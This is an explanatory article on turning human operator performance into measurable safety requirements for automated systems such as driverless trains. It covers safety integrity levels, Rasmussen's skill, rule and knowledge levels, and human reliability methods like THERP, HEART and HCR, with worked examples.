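# Turning human operator performance into measurable safety requirements for automated systems

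## What has to be specified when a machine replaces an operator

In safety engineering, an operator is a person who performs or supervises a task on which other people's safety depends, such as a train driver, a pilot, a car driver, or a control room worker at a chemical or nuclear plant. Engineers have been handing parts of such tasks to machines for decades, and each time someone has to decide how well the machine must perform. The usual starting point is the performance of the person it replaces, but for many tasks nobody has ever recorded it.

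A train driver, for example, watches the track for people, cars, fallen trees and anything else the train could hit, and can respond only with the horn and the brake. Tagiew and Balaji (2025), in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*, relate about 69% of a driver's tasks to visual perception, and they regard errors in watching the track as having the gravest consequences. Yet railways have never set a numerical requirement for this task, such as a maximum share of pedestrians a driver may miss. A machine that takes over the task needs such a figure, because no computer vision system will find every obstacle and the authority that certifies it must have a target to test it against.

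Driverless metros have run since the 1970s without raising this question. *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)* (2026) explains that restricted access and platform doors allow metro systems to be designed on the assumption that the track is clear. Open lines have level crossings, trespassers and falling trees, and fencing off the lines costs too much. Trials on open lines are still small. *Results of automatically stabling* (2026), from the European Union's rail research partnership, Europe's Rail, describes 49 autonomous runs on the Dutch line between Hengelo and Enschede from June to September 2025. The runs covered about 392 km in 9 hours and 45 minutes, mostly in daylight and in dry or mildly wet weather, with a safety driver on board.

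### The parts of a requirement

Safety engineers begin with hazards, which are conditions that could lead to an accident, like an obstacle in the path of a moving train or a train running too fast for the curve ahead. A safety function is an action that prevents a hazard or stops it from becoming an accident, such as detecting the obstacle and braking.

The International Electrotechnical Commission publishes the general standard for such functions, IEC 61508. Its basic guide to the standard (IEC, 2004) uses the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover, which a worker lifts to clean the blade. The requirement is that when the cover rises by 5 mm or more, the motor must lose power and the brake must stop the blade within one second, and the function must reach "safety integrity level 2". The 5 mm and the one second come from a hazard analysis and describe what the function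 has to do. The integrity level sets how reliably the function has to do it, based on a risk assessment that considers how badly the blade could injure someone and how often workers lift the cover.

A usable requirement for any machine specifies a function with an input and an output, a metric, a threshold, the conditions in which the threshold applies, and a way to test it. For a blade that must stop when its cover is lifted, the input is the position of the cover and the output is the blade at rest. The metric is the stopping time, and the threshold could be one second. This is easy to test by lifting the cover and timing how long the blade takes to stop.

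Watching the track is harder to turn into a measurable requirement. The British rail regulator's guidance, *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (Office of Rail and Road, 2024), requires an unattended passenger train to detect obstacles in its path and brake automatically, "so far as is reasonably practicable", and to look further ahead as its speed rises. It does not specify the obstacle size, the distance or what share of obstacles the train may miss. Fowler and Graebner (2023) also omit these figures from the requirements they draft for an imaginary metro in *An IEC 61508 Viewpoint on the Safety Assessment of Railway Control Systems*. They limit the probability of a train overrunning the end of its safe route to 10⁻⁹ per operating hour, but for obstacles they require only prevention, or detection in time to brake and avoid a collision.

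On an open line, requiring a machine to detect obstacles in time to avoid a collision would be very demanding. Tagiew (2023) calculates in *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* that a train at 130 km/h that brakes at 1 m/s² needs 652 m to stop. In one of the field measurements collected there, drivers noticed a person in daylight at a median distance of 240 m. A machine that met the requirement at that speed would far outperform those drivers.

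For the metric, Tagiew proposes plotting the distance by which a system has detected a given percentage of obstacles against the number of false alarms per hour. False alarms matter because many trains cannot release the emergency brake until they have fully stopped, and stopping blocks the line and can damage the vehicle. A designer can usually increase detection distance by accepting more false alarms, so a threshold for distance alone would be easy to meet and of little use.

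Results on this metric vary with the type of obstacle, train speed, track curvature, light and weather. A threshold therefore needs an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which an automated system has to work. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026) cites a simple one for a camera that inspects welds: a range of brightness, rotation of up to 30 degrees either way and a shift of up to 5 mm. Nobody can define the conditions on an open railway so neatly. *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026) notes that national authorities may set different minimum sizes for an obstacle, so even the definition of an obstacle can differ between countries.

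The first benchmark suite for railway perception, *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)*, appeared only recently. It provides datasets and evaluation rules for comparing detectors on five problems, including finding rails and objects. A detector's score is not enough to estimate the risk of accidents, because common scores such as mean average precision rate single images, as Tagiew points out, while a train approaching an obstacle produces a long sequence of them.

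### Failures per demand and failures per hour

Human performance and technical performance are usually measured in different units. The human error probability (HEP) is the number of errors on a task divided by the number of opportunities for error. A driver who misses two signals in 10,000 has an HEP of 0.0002. The closest technical equivalent is the probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that a safety function fails when it has to act. Both are measured per occasion, not per unit of time.

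European railways set safety requirements for technical functions as a tolerable functional failure rate (TFFR), the highest acceptable number of dangerous failures of a function per hour of operation. Europe's Rail's *Safety analysis for ATO functions* (2025), a study of automatic train operation, takes its starting values from EU rules, which set 10⁻⁹ per hour where a failure could kill many people and 10⁻⁷ per hour where it could affect a very small number of people and kill at least one.

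There are four safety integrity levels (SILs), and SIL 4 is the strictest. Each level has one band for functions that act on demand and another for functions in continuous use. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025) give both bands in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions*.

| Level | On demand: probability of failure | Continuous use: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
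| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

Railways use the hourly column. At its strictest end, 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, a function would fail about once in 114,000 years of continuous running. Each level also sets requirements for how engineers develop the function, and development becomes more rigorous, slower and more expensive towards SIL 4.

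The two columns look like one scale shifted by a factor of 10,000, and it is tempting to read across them. That works only for a function that has to act about once in 10,000 hours, or a little over a year. In general the link runs through the demand rate, which is how often the situation arises:

hazard rate = demand rate × probability of failure on demand

Suppose that a detector misses one obstacle in a thousand. On a line where an obstacle appears once in 10,000 hours of running, the detector causes 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, which falls in the SIL 2 band. On a line with an obstacle every 100 hours, the same detector causes 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is outside the SIL bands. Lundteigen and colleagues instead start from a fixed accident frequency for a plant's flare system, which burns off surplus gas, and derive the required probability of failure. When they raise the demands from 2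 to 20 a year, that probability drops from 0.005 to 0.0005 and the level rises from SIL 2 to SIL 3, whereas a requirement in failures per hour would have stayed the same.

An accuracy percentage cannot be compared directly with an hourly failure rate. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, most of them engineers at the train manufacturer Alstom, compare the 80–99% accuracy that AI models typically aim for with the hourly rates for each SIL and conclude that the models fall short. They may well be right, but the comparison doesn't show it. A model with 99% accuracy gets one input in a hundred wrong, which is 360 wrong answers an hour if a camera takes ten images a second. Some of these are false alarms, and an obstacle stays in view for many images, so a wrong answer does not necessarily mean a missed obstacle. The number of obstacles the system misses in an hour depends on how often obstacles appear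 and on whether the errors come singly or in long runs.

A short trial also cannot establish the missing failure rate. Ten hours of running between Hengelo and Enschede can show that the equipment works together on a real line, but they provide almost no evidence about a failure that may happen once in ten million hours.

Watching the track also doesn't fit clearly into either column. The driver watches all the time, but has to brake for an obstacle only when one appears. The process industry has a similar middle category for functions that act on demand more than once a year. Its standard, IEC 61511, permits either measure but includes no guidance on how to choose. The choice can change the level a function needs.

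### What the driver still does at each grade

Railways use grades of automation (GoA) to describe how much of the work a machine has taken over. The table combines descriptions from Europe's Rail and the Office of Rail and Road.

| Grade | Staff on the train | What people still do | Who watches the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoA1 | Driver | Drive, with a protection system that supervises speed | Driver |
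| GoA2 | Driver | Start the automatic driving, sometimes work the doors, take over when something goes wrong | Driver |
| GoA3 | Attendant | Sometimes work the doors, take control in an emergency | Technical system |
| GoA4 | Nobody able to drive | Handle some emergencies from a control centre | Technical system |

At GoA2 the machine accelerates and brakes, but safety still depends partly on the driver watching the track. At GoA3 no driver keeps watch, so the system needs requirements for a task that railways never had to specify. The German trade journal Eisenbahningenieur (2025) reported that trains on open track use no sensors to perceive their surroundings up to and including GoA2, and that a project on parking trains automatically had to define the requirements for that task for the first time. Europe's Rail found that existing codes of practice generally assume a driver, and that none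 deals specifically with GoA3 or GoA4 in complex railway environments.

### Tasks, functions and two ways to fall short

A task has steps and a goal, while a function has inputs and outputs, a difference Tagiew and Balaji call subtle. Human error probabilities are defined for tasks and integrity levels for functions, so a human error probability can be applied to a machine only where a function corresponds to a task.

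To keep the train from hitting anything, the driver scans the line, notices a shape, works out what it is and what it may do next, and then acts. *Beyond object identification*, a study of how train drivers judge the risk of collision, assumes that they interpret what they see to anticipate how the situation will unfold. An engineer has to divide this task into parts such as detecting objects, estimating their distance, predicting the train's own path and predicting where each object will move. Object detection takes camera images and outputs a list of objects. It has no obvious human error probability, because the driver never does it separately from the rest.

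An operator's work can also be hard to divide into separate functions. Europe's Rail considered what would happen if each output of its driving and reaction functions were missing, unwanted, early, late or wrong. It left perception to a separate analysis, but conceded that seeing and reacting "cannot be easily functionally split". A list of functions may omit some of the driver's work. The Office of Rail and Road mentions noticing track defects and severe weather, and dealing with people's behaviour when no other staff are on the train.

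Once engineers have defined a function, it can fall short because a component breaks, such as when a camera goes dark or a cable comes loose. It can also fall short when every component works, such as when the camera delivers a clear image of a person in dark clothing at night but the software does not detect the person. Human drivers have similar problems, since they may fall ill at the controls or fail to see a person even when alert.

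Fowler and Graebner argue that safety assessments have focused too much on breakdowns. In their reading of IEC 61508, designers must first show that the system reduces the risk enough when everything works, and only then add the risk that failures bring back. An obstacle-detection camera that is working normally may still miss a person in dark clothing. Its failure rate does not include such misses unless the specification counts a missed obstacle as a dangerous failure, so a system with a very low failure rate can still detect obstacles poorly.

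Deriving a safety requirement for a machine from a driver's performance takes three steps: measure the performance, choose how good is good enough, and assign the result to a technical function. Performance is easiest to measure when the driver reacts to a familiar signal, harder when the driver applies a rule, and hardest when no rule fits and the driver has to reason. Choosing the standard is partly a legal matter. The Office of Rail and Road expects a technical system to be at least as safe as the people it replaces, and EU rules allow a comparison with an existing system that has an acceptable safety record, which Tagiew and Balaji take to include a human driver. Assigning the result to a technical function requires converting a probability per obstacle into a rate per hour, for a function that no driver performed in isolation.

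## Skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based performance

Jens Rasmussen of Denmark's Risø National Laboratory introduced the distinction between reacting to a familiar signal, applying a rule and reasoning without one. *Technical Review of Human Performance Models and Taxonomies of Human Error* (Isaac, Shorrock and colleagues, 2002) traces the distinction to a 1974 study of technicians who talked through their reasoning while looking for faults in electronic equipment.

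Rasmussen set out the full account in 1983. Industrial plants ran automatically most of the time but relied on their staff when something unforeseen happened, and engineers wanted to predict how well the staff would cope. Rasmussen thought that reliability engineers had rushed to quantify human performance. He asked for a set of models rather than one quantitative model of the whole operator. Each model would be reliable for a defined category of work conditions, and a qualitative framework would show how the models fit together.

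*Approaches to Human Performance Modeling*, a chapter from the US National Research Council, favours an overall model for designing systems, because narrow models fail outside the conditions they came from. One narrow model, developed by Senders, predicted how often people look at each instrument on a panel from how quickly its pointer moved. It worked in the laboratory, where practised observers only had to report extreme readings. When other researchers applied it to a real cockpit, they had to assume that pilots looked at the instruments considerably more often than the model predicted. The example also supports Rasmussen's caution that a figure for human performance means little without the conditions in which it was measured.

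### Three levels in one shift

A train driver may use all three levels within a few minutes. Skill-based performance is practised, largely automatic action in response to familiar signals. The driver uses it to hold a steady speed or to brake for a platform by feel. Once the driver intends to stop, the hand movements follow without conscious control. They are often too quick for the driver to correct errors as they appear, so they depend on the driver's practised sense of how the train will respond. Rasmussen cites an experiment in which people tracked a target that moved back and forth. When the target moved faster than about half a cycle to one cycle per second, they stopped correcting errors and began to produce the pattern themselves.

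Rasmussen calls the information at this level a signal, meaning a continuous quantity in space and time, such as the shrinking distance to the platform. Skilled people usually can't explain what information they use or how they control the movement.

The driver then passes a yellow light, which warns that the next signal may be red, and slows down as the rulebook requires. This is rule-based performance: recognising a known situation and applying a stored or written rule to it. The rule may come from a manual, a colleague or the driver's own experience, and the driver can normally state it. In Rasmussen's vocabulary the yellow light is a sign, although railways call it a signal. By convention it stands for a state of the line and triggers an action. The driver doesn't need to know why the line ahead is occupied, and the light wouldn't help the driver work out what to do if something unfamiliar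 happened there.

Further on, smoke is drifting across the track, and a person beside it is waving in a way that matches no hand signal the driver has learned. Stopping at once might leave the passengers in the smoke, while driving on might take the train into whatever the person is trying to warn about. No known rule fits, so the driver needs knowledge-based performance, which is reasoning from an understanding of the system and its goals. The driver has to choose a goal, think of possible plans and predict what each would lead to. The smoke has become a symbol, a piece of information the driver can reason with because it connects to ideas about fire, wind and trains. Such reasoning is slow, and people can keep only a few parts of a problem in mind at once. Rasmussen noted that they seldom go back to explore an alternative once they have started on a line of reasoning.

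Rasmussen stressed that the levels interact and are not alternatives. While thinking about the smoke, the driver still controls the brake by feel. The same information can also serve at any level, as Rasmussen showed with a flowmeter on a control panel. The reading is a signal when an operator continuously adjusts the flow to keep the needle on a set point. If the valve is closed and the needle is in the wrong place, the reading is a sign to recalibrate the meter. If recalibration doesn't help, the reading becomes a symbol as the operator tries to work out where the flow could be coming from and may suspect a leak.

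Moving from signs to symbols can be difficult under pressure. Rasmussen quoted testimony that operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant gave to the US Congress after the 1979 accident there. One had taken a high reading to mean there was too much coolant, because he interpreted the gauge using an emergency procedure written for a different kind of accident. Another described the crew trying to decide which procedure to follow, when nobody had written one for what was happening.

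### The errors that go with each level

The British psychologist James Reason based a classification of errors on Rasmussen's levels. In the summary given by Surfing Complexity's *From Rasmussen to Moylan* (2026), slips and lapses happen at the skill-based level, while rule-based and knowledge-based mistakes happen at the levels they are named after.

In a slip or a lapse, the plan is sound but the person does not carry it out as intended. *What do family physicians consider an error?* gives Reason's distinction that a slip is an observable action that goes wrong through a failure of attention, while a lapse is more internal and comes from a failure of memory. In a mistake, the plan itself is wrong. Borghini, Aricò and colleagues (2017) explain in *EEG-Based Cognitive Control Behaviour Assessment* that a rule-based mistake can involve applying a good rule in the wrong situation or applying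 a bad rule. The table applies these types to a train driver.

| Level | Type of error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Skill-based | Slip | The driver reaches for the horn and operates the wrong control |
| Skill-based | Lapse | The driver forgets a scheduled stop |
| Rule-based | Good rule, wrong situation | The driver brakes at the usual point although the rails are slippery |
| Rule-based | Bad rule | The driver uses an unsafe shortcut learned from a colleague |
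| Knowledge-based | Faulty reasoning | The driver decides that the smoke comes from a garden fire, when a car is burning on the next crossing |

Reason also explained why people sometimes apply a rule when they should work the problem out. According to *The interrelatedness of error prevention and error management*, he thought people naturally look for a ready-made answer first because applying a rule takes less time and effort. The crew at Three Mile Island, for example, looked for a ready-made answer first.

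The outcome of an error rarely reveals its type. In *What causes medication administration errors in a mental health hospital?*, a nurse recalled giving a patient co-codamol instead of codeine. The nurse had seen the word "codeine", but was busy and remembered that the patient had always taken co-codamol. The researchers classified this as a skill-based error. If a nurse had given the same tablet because they wrongly believed the two drugs were interchangeable, the error would have been a knowledge-based mistake. Only the nurse's account distinguishes the two cases. Even with such accounts, some of the errors in *Prescribing errors by junior doctors* fitted more than one of Reason's categories.

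Railway records have the same limitation. If a train passes a red signal, the driver may have been distracted, forgotten the yellow light before it or acted on a signal for the neighbouring track. A human error probability calculated from such records combines errors with different causes, and the proportion of each may change with training, tiredness or the layout of the line.

### Why a task has no fixed level

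A trainee driver braking for a station may have to work out the braking point from the speed and the gradient, which is knowledge-based performance. After some practice the trainee learns to start braking at a certain bridge, which is rule-based, and after some years no longer thinks about the bridge, which is skill-based. Isaac and colleagues compare these levels with the three phases of learning a skill that the psychologists Fitts and Posner described in 1967, which begin with conscious thought and end with automatic action. The progression can also reverse, as an experienced driver on an unfamiliar type of train may have to think about braking again.

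Two experiments used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, to try to detect which level a person was using. Borghini and colleagues tested 15 experienced air traffic controllers and 22 students in a realistic 45-minute simulation, with two events designed for each level. Measuring the distance between two aircraft on the screen was meant to be skill-based, and resolving a conflict between two flights was meant to be rule-based. In a knowledge-based event, an aircraft left its planned route while its pilot insisted that it was on course.

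For the experienced controllers, software could distinguish all three kinds of event better than chance. Most students missed the knowledge event, an aircraft leaving its route, so the researchers could compare only the skill and rule events for them. The software separated those two less well for students than for experienced controllers, which fits the idea that students still have to give some thought to actions that experts perform automatically. But the controllers kept directing other traffic during every event, so no event involved one level alone.

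Amore, Germano and colleagues (2025), in *Brain Cortical Area Characterization...*, tried to remove that problem by using simpler tasks. Eleven young men used a joystick to move a cursor along a track. In the rule-based version, they had to follow symbols, such as a triangle meaning "climb". In one knowledge-based version, the joystick's axes were rotated by 90 degrees, and participants had to discover this themselves. Questionnaires about attention, automation and familiarity showed no significant difference between the levels. The software never reached 60% accuracy in separating all three levels and had particular trouble distinguishing skill-based from rule-based performance.

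When the researchers merged skill and rule into one class, the best model distinguished it from knowledge with an average accuracy of 74%, though results for individual participants ranged from 46% to 94%. Even this result may overstate what the model detected, because the researchers labelled the recordings by task and assumed that each task produced the intended level. Participants also took longer over the knowledge-based tasks and performed worse on them, so the model may have partly detected difficulty. An observer in a driver's cab has little chance of separating skill from rule by watching if this cannot be done reliably with 61 electrodes in a laboratory.

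### Criticism and defence of the scheme

Published criticism focuses on this uncertainty. Isaac and colleagues report that Dougherty (1992) found the three levels ambiguous and the transitions between them hard to define. Dougherty doubted that the brain stores rules, though other researchers strongly disagreed. Dougherty also complained that the scheme had led to "silly adaptations" in human reliability analysis (HRA), a family of methods for estimating the probability of human error. Some of these methods use a different response-time curve for each level, so the choice of level can change the estimated probability.

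Rasmussen's related "stepladder" model divides a decision into eight stages, from noticing that something needs attention to carrying out a procedure. Experienced people take shortcuts between the stages. Hollnagel objected in 1993 that people rarely progress through a decision in such an orderly way, and that the model does not explain what makes someone take a shortcut. The three levels likewise do not explain when an operator will stop following a rule and start to think, which an analyst needs to know to predict the operator's performance.

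The defence is that Rasmussen meant to describe how people control their actions, not to classify tasks. He had already written in 1983 that the boundary between skill-based and rule-based performance depends on a person's training and attention. He also held that whether information serves as a signal, a sign or a symbol depends on the perceiver's intentions and expectations. In *Ecological Interface Design*, Vicente and Rasmussen accordingly call the scheme a taxonomy of "cognitive control" and use it to design displays that support all three levels without forcing people to think harder than the task demands.

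This answers the objection that the levels overlap, but it also means that the scheme is a poor tool for classifying tasks. Two analysts can agree on every detail of a task and still assign it to different levels because they have different operators in mind. Isaac and colleagues consider the scheme robust in practical use, but suspect that much of its success comes from being plausible and easy to understand.

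### Sorting a job description before automating it

A job description alone does not give an engineer who plans to automate a driver's job enough information to classify each task as skill, rule or knowledge. An entry such as "respond to signals" states a result but not how the driver achieves it. The classification also depends on the driver's experience and the conditions, so the engineer would have to specify both. A job description is also likely to overrepresent rules. Drivers can state the rules they follow but cannot describe most of their skills, so a list compiled from rulebooks and interviews will tend to omit the skills.

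Even an entry that looks like a pure rule usually depends on a skill. *The Skill Assumption* (van Paassen, Reitsma and colleagues, 2021) shows this with the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. A faulty sensor caused a system called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly by adjusting the trim, the setting that helps hold the nose at a given angle. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond to such a malfunction with an existing checklist, whose first five steps they knew by heart. Performing a checklist is usually classified as rule-based.

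But the pilots first had to recognise that the checklist applied. It covered trim movement that "occurs continuously", whereas MCAS moved the trim in bursts, and another system on the 737 often moves the trim by itself for several seconds. On the Lion Air flight, the first of the two to crash, the crew also faced conflicting speed and altitude readings and a stall warning. Van Paassen and colleagues argue that the pilots probably knew the steps but had never had the chance to learn what the trigger looked like, so they had to reason out the problem in too little time. This is an interpretation of the accident record, but the aircraft's previous flight gives it some support. The crew on that flight switched off the electric trim after an extra pilot in the observer's seat, who was not busy flying, noticed what the trim was doing.

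For a machine that replaces a train driver, the rule "stop at a red signal" is likewise the easy part of the requirement. It also has to cover how reliably the machine recognises a red signal in low sun or fog, and whether the machine can tell which track the signal belongs to.

A person who follows a rule can notice that the result makes no sense and begin to reason. *Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) applies Rasmussen's levels to MCAS itself and treats it as a rule with three conditions: the sensor indicated that the nose was too high, the autopilot was off and the wing flaps were fully retracted. During the fatal flights, the sensor indicated a stall from the start, even though the aircraft took off, accelerated and climbed normally. A person who saw that reading and understood how aircraft fly would have concluded that the sensor was broken.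 MCAS had no such check and moved the trim as soon as all three conditions were met.

Boeing later changed MCAS so that it activates only if the aircraft's two sensors agree to within 5.5 degrees, and only once per event. The first condition turns a doubt that a knowledgeable person might have had into a rule that a machine can apply. Boeing's engineers could write that rule because they now knew how the sensor could fail.

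## Estimating human error probabilities

Rasmussen's levels describe how an operator controls an action, but an engineer setting a benchmark for a machine needs to know how often the action fails. Accident statistics rarely show this. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) cites a US government figure that attributes 94% of road crashes to driver error. The figure covers only journeys that ended in a crash, so it does not measure how often drivers make errors, and the designer of a driverless car cannot use it as a target.

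There may be almost no data on errors in rare emergencies, so human reliability analysis (HRA) estimates the human error probability (HEP) from the type of task and the conditions in which someone performs it. Many of the methods come from the nuclear industry, where engineers calculate how combinations of failures could lead to an accident. They can get a pump's failure rate from maintenance records, but they also need the probability that the crew will forget to start it.

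### From a task description to a probability

The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) is arguably the first human reliability analysis method, according to *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence* (Skogstad, Boring and Hayes, 2024). Alan Swain described it in the early 1960s and published the full handbook with Henry Guttmann in 1983, for use in nuclear control rooms. An analyst divides a task into small steps, such as reading a gauge or turning a switch, and looks up a nominal human error probability for each step in the handbook's tables. The analyst then adjusts these values for performance shaping factors, conditions such as time pressure or training that raise or lower the chance of error. Finally, the analyst considers whether somebody would catch each error in time and combines the probabilities for all the steps.

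THERP estimates diagnosis errors separately, using a curve for the probability of failure that starts at 1 just after an alarm and falls as the crew has more time to think. Experts set the curve's shape by consensus, without measured response times. The method therefore has the least support for diagnosis, the part of the job that is hardest to observe. Analysts still use THERP's numbers, including in industries and with technology that the handbook was not written for.

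The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which J. C. Williams developed in the 1980s, takes less work because the analyst treats the task as a whole. The analyst chooses the closest match from a short list of generic tasks, each with a nominal HEP, and then identifies the adverse conditions that apply. For each condition HEART gives a maximum effect, which is the number of times the condition could multiply the HEP at its worst. The analyst judges what proportion of this effect is present, from 0 to 1, and multiplies the nominal HEP by one factor for each condition:

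factor = (maximum effect − 1) × assessed proportion + 1

At a proportion of 0, the factor is 1 and the human error probability does not change. At a proportion of 1, the factor equals the maximum effect.

Suppose a train driver must perform a routine, well-practised action with a nominal HEP of 0.02, but is short of time. HEART gives a shortage of time a maximum effect of 11. If the analyst judges the proportion of this effect that applies to be 0.4, the factor is (11 − 1) × 0.4 + 1 = 5, and the HEP rises to 0.02 × 5 = 0.10, or one error in ten attempts.

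The calculation is quick, but the result depends heavily on the analyst's judgement that the proportion is 0.4. A proportion of 0.2 would give an HEP of 0.06, and 0.8 would give 0.18. Multiplying the factors also treats the conditions as independent. A shortage of time causes stress, so an analyst who enters both may count some of the same pressure twice. The formula can also produce a probability above 1. An unfamiliar situation has a maximum effect of 17, so if it and a shortage of time both applied in full, the HEP would be 0.02 × 11 × 17 = 3.74, which the analyst would have to cap at 1.

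*Review of human reliability assessment methods* (Bell and Holroyd, 2009) notes that several high-hazard industries have developed their own methods. Railway Action Reliability Assessment (RARA), the British railway version of HEART, keeps HEART's calculation but describes the generic tasks in railway terms. This makes them easier to match to what a driver or signaller does, but the analyst still has to judge the proportions.

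The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, has since built a method of its own, the Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS). Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra (2022), in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, set out the version that NRC staff use in risk assessments, for example when a plant applies to change its licence. The analyst considers five ways in which a critical task can fail: the crew does not detect the information, misunderstands it, makes the wrong decision, carries out the action wrongly or fails to coordinate with another team. Together these give a probability of cognitive failure. The analyst separately estimates the probability that time runs out, and combines the two:

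HEP = 1 − (1 − probability of cognitive failure) × (1 − probability of running out of time)

With a 0.02 probability of cognitive failure and a 0.05 probability of running out of time, the HEP is 1 − 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.069. This structure is more useful than HEART's single number for someone planning to automate a task, because a machine may take over detection while a person still makes the decision. However, the NRC collected the underlying numbers from a mix of nuclear plants and simulators, other industries, published experiments and expert judgement.

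### A separate curve for each level

The Human Cognitive Reliability (HCR) model tried to turn Rasmussen's three levels directly into numbers. Hannaman and colleagues developed it in 1984 for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the research organisation of the US electricity industry. The model estimates the probability that a control room crew has still not responded at time *t* after the first indication of a problem:

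P(t) = exp{ −[ (t / T − C) / A ]^B }

*T* is the median response time, by which half of all crews have responded. *A*, *B* and *C* are coefficients that depend on the level of performance. The formula applies once *t/T* exceeds *C*, and until then the probability of no response is 1. The commonly printed coefficients are:

| Level | C (earliest response, as a share of the median) | A (scale) | B (shape) |
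|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-based | 0.7 | 0.407 | 1.2 |
| Rule-based | 0.6 | 0.601 | 0.9 |
| Knowledge-based | 0.5 | 0.791 | 0.8 |

Suppose a crew's median response time is 60 seconds and it has 120 seconds to respond, twice the median. For rule-based performance, (2 − 0.6) / 0.601 is 2.33. Raised to the power of 0.9, this becomes 2.14, and exp(−2.14) is 0.12, so about one crew in eight would run out of time. The next table gives the same calculation for other levels and times.

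| Time available | Skill-based | Rule-based | Knowledge-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| The median | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Twice the median | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Three times the median | 0.0003 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Four times the median | 0.000004 | 0.009 | 0.04 |

All three curves pass through 0.50 at the median, as they must, but then separate quickly. Choosing the knowledge level instead of the skill level raises the HEP about tenfold when the available time is twice the median, and more than 8,000-fold when it is four times the median. Differences this large are a serious problem when analysts cannot reliably agree on the level.

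The analyst also adjusts the median response time for the crew's experience, the stress of the situation and the quality of the displays and controls. If inexperience lengthened the median in the example from 60 to 90 seconds, the rule-based HEP would rise from 0.12 to 0.30. The result covers only crews that respond too late, so a crew that promptly takes the wrong action counts as a success.

EPRI tested the HCR model in the second half of the 1980s with crews in the training simulators of eight nuclear plants. Hannaman and Worledge (1988), in *Some developments in human reliability analysis approaches and tools*, describe the experiments as a way to validate EPRI's models of time-dependent actions. Worledge, Joksimovich and Spurgin (1988), in *Interim results and conclusions of the EPRI operator reliability experiments program*, judged the model's basic hypotheses "partially valid" and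 called for more work.

The model that replaced it, HCR/ORE (for "operator reliability experiments"), no longer has a curve for each of Rasmussen's levels. It assumes that response times follow a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. The probability of no response is

P(t) = 1 − Φ( ln(t / T) / σ )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ measures how much crews vary. The value of σ depends on the type of cue. In pressurised water reactors, the average was 0.57 when crews responded to an alarm or a changed reading, 0.38 when they had to act once a reading passed a limit, and 0.77 when they had to act before a reading became critical. With twice the median time available, these values give HEPs of 0.11, 0.03 and 0.18.

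This is almost the same range as the 0.02 to 0.19 of the original model. The improvement is in how the analyst chooses the curve. A written procedure usually shows whether the crew must act before or after a limit, but nobody can see whether the crew is applying a rule or reasoning. A requirement for a machine should likewise refer to the cue and the deadline, because both can be observed without a theory of what the driver was thinking.

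The median time also varied widely in the experiments. Crews needed 500 seconds on average to isolate a leaking steam generator, but the medians ranged from 220 to 1,021 seconds. If 1,000 seconds were available, an analyst relying on the average would assume that crews had twice the median time. Where the median was 1,021 seconds, more than half the crews would miss the deadline.

*Evaluation of the Use of Engineering Judgments Applied to Analytical Human Reliability* (Kohlhepp, 2005) describes EPRI software that lets analysts choose among HCR/ORE, THERP, ASEP (a simplified form of THERP), and a set of decision trees. The choice would be a matter of convenience if the methods gave similar answers.

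### Testing the estimates against real crews

Two large studies compared estimated error probabilities with what trained crews did. In the NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study*, published in 2014, 14 crews of licensed operators worked through simulated accidents at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. Thirteen teams of analysts predicted how likely the crews were to fail at 15 defined actions. The crews did not know the scenarios in advance, and the staff who analysed their performance did not know the predictions.

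One scenario began with a ruptured tube in a steam generator, where heat from the reactor's radioactive water turns separate, clean water into steam. The crew had to find out which generator was leaking and isolate it. In the simple version, all 14 crews did so in time. In the complex version, the radiation readings that normally reveal the leak had failed, and 7 of the 14 crews missed the deadline. The required action was the same in both versions, so no single HEP for "isolating a leaking steam generator" could have been right for both.

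Even after the NRC set aside the highest and lowest estimates for each action, the analysts' remaining estimates differed by a factor of about 10 in one type of accident and about 100 in the other. If an engineer used one of these estimates to set a machine's required probability of failure on demand, the choice of analyst could shift the requirement by one or two safety integrity levels.

No method was consistently cautious either. A method that gave one of the highest estimates for one action often gave one of the lowest for another, and the NRC warned regulators not to assume that any method produces a safe upper limit. Even a method that did would be unsafe for setting machine benchmarks. An HEP that is too high leads to more precautions in a plant's risk assessment, but as a benchmark it allows the machine to fail more often than the person did.

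Many methods also produced error probabilities that were too low for the hardest actions. One team using ASEP estimated an HEP of 0.025 for an action that every crew failed. The team had assumed that crews would diagnose the problem correctly once they were following the right emergency procedure, so its estimate covered only errors in carrying out the steps.

A second type of accident shows why this assumption fails. The steam generators had lost their water supply, and before they ran dry the crew had to switch to cooling the reactor by pumping water into its own cooling circuit and letting it out through valves. In the complex version, two of the three level readings that should have prompted the switch were faulty. Seven of ten crews switched too late. Some watched the levels but were too absorbed in the procedure for restoring the water supply to work out what the readings meant, so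 in Rasmussen's terms they kept following a rule when they needed to reason.

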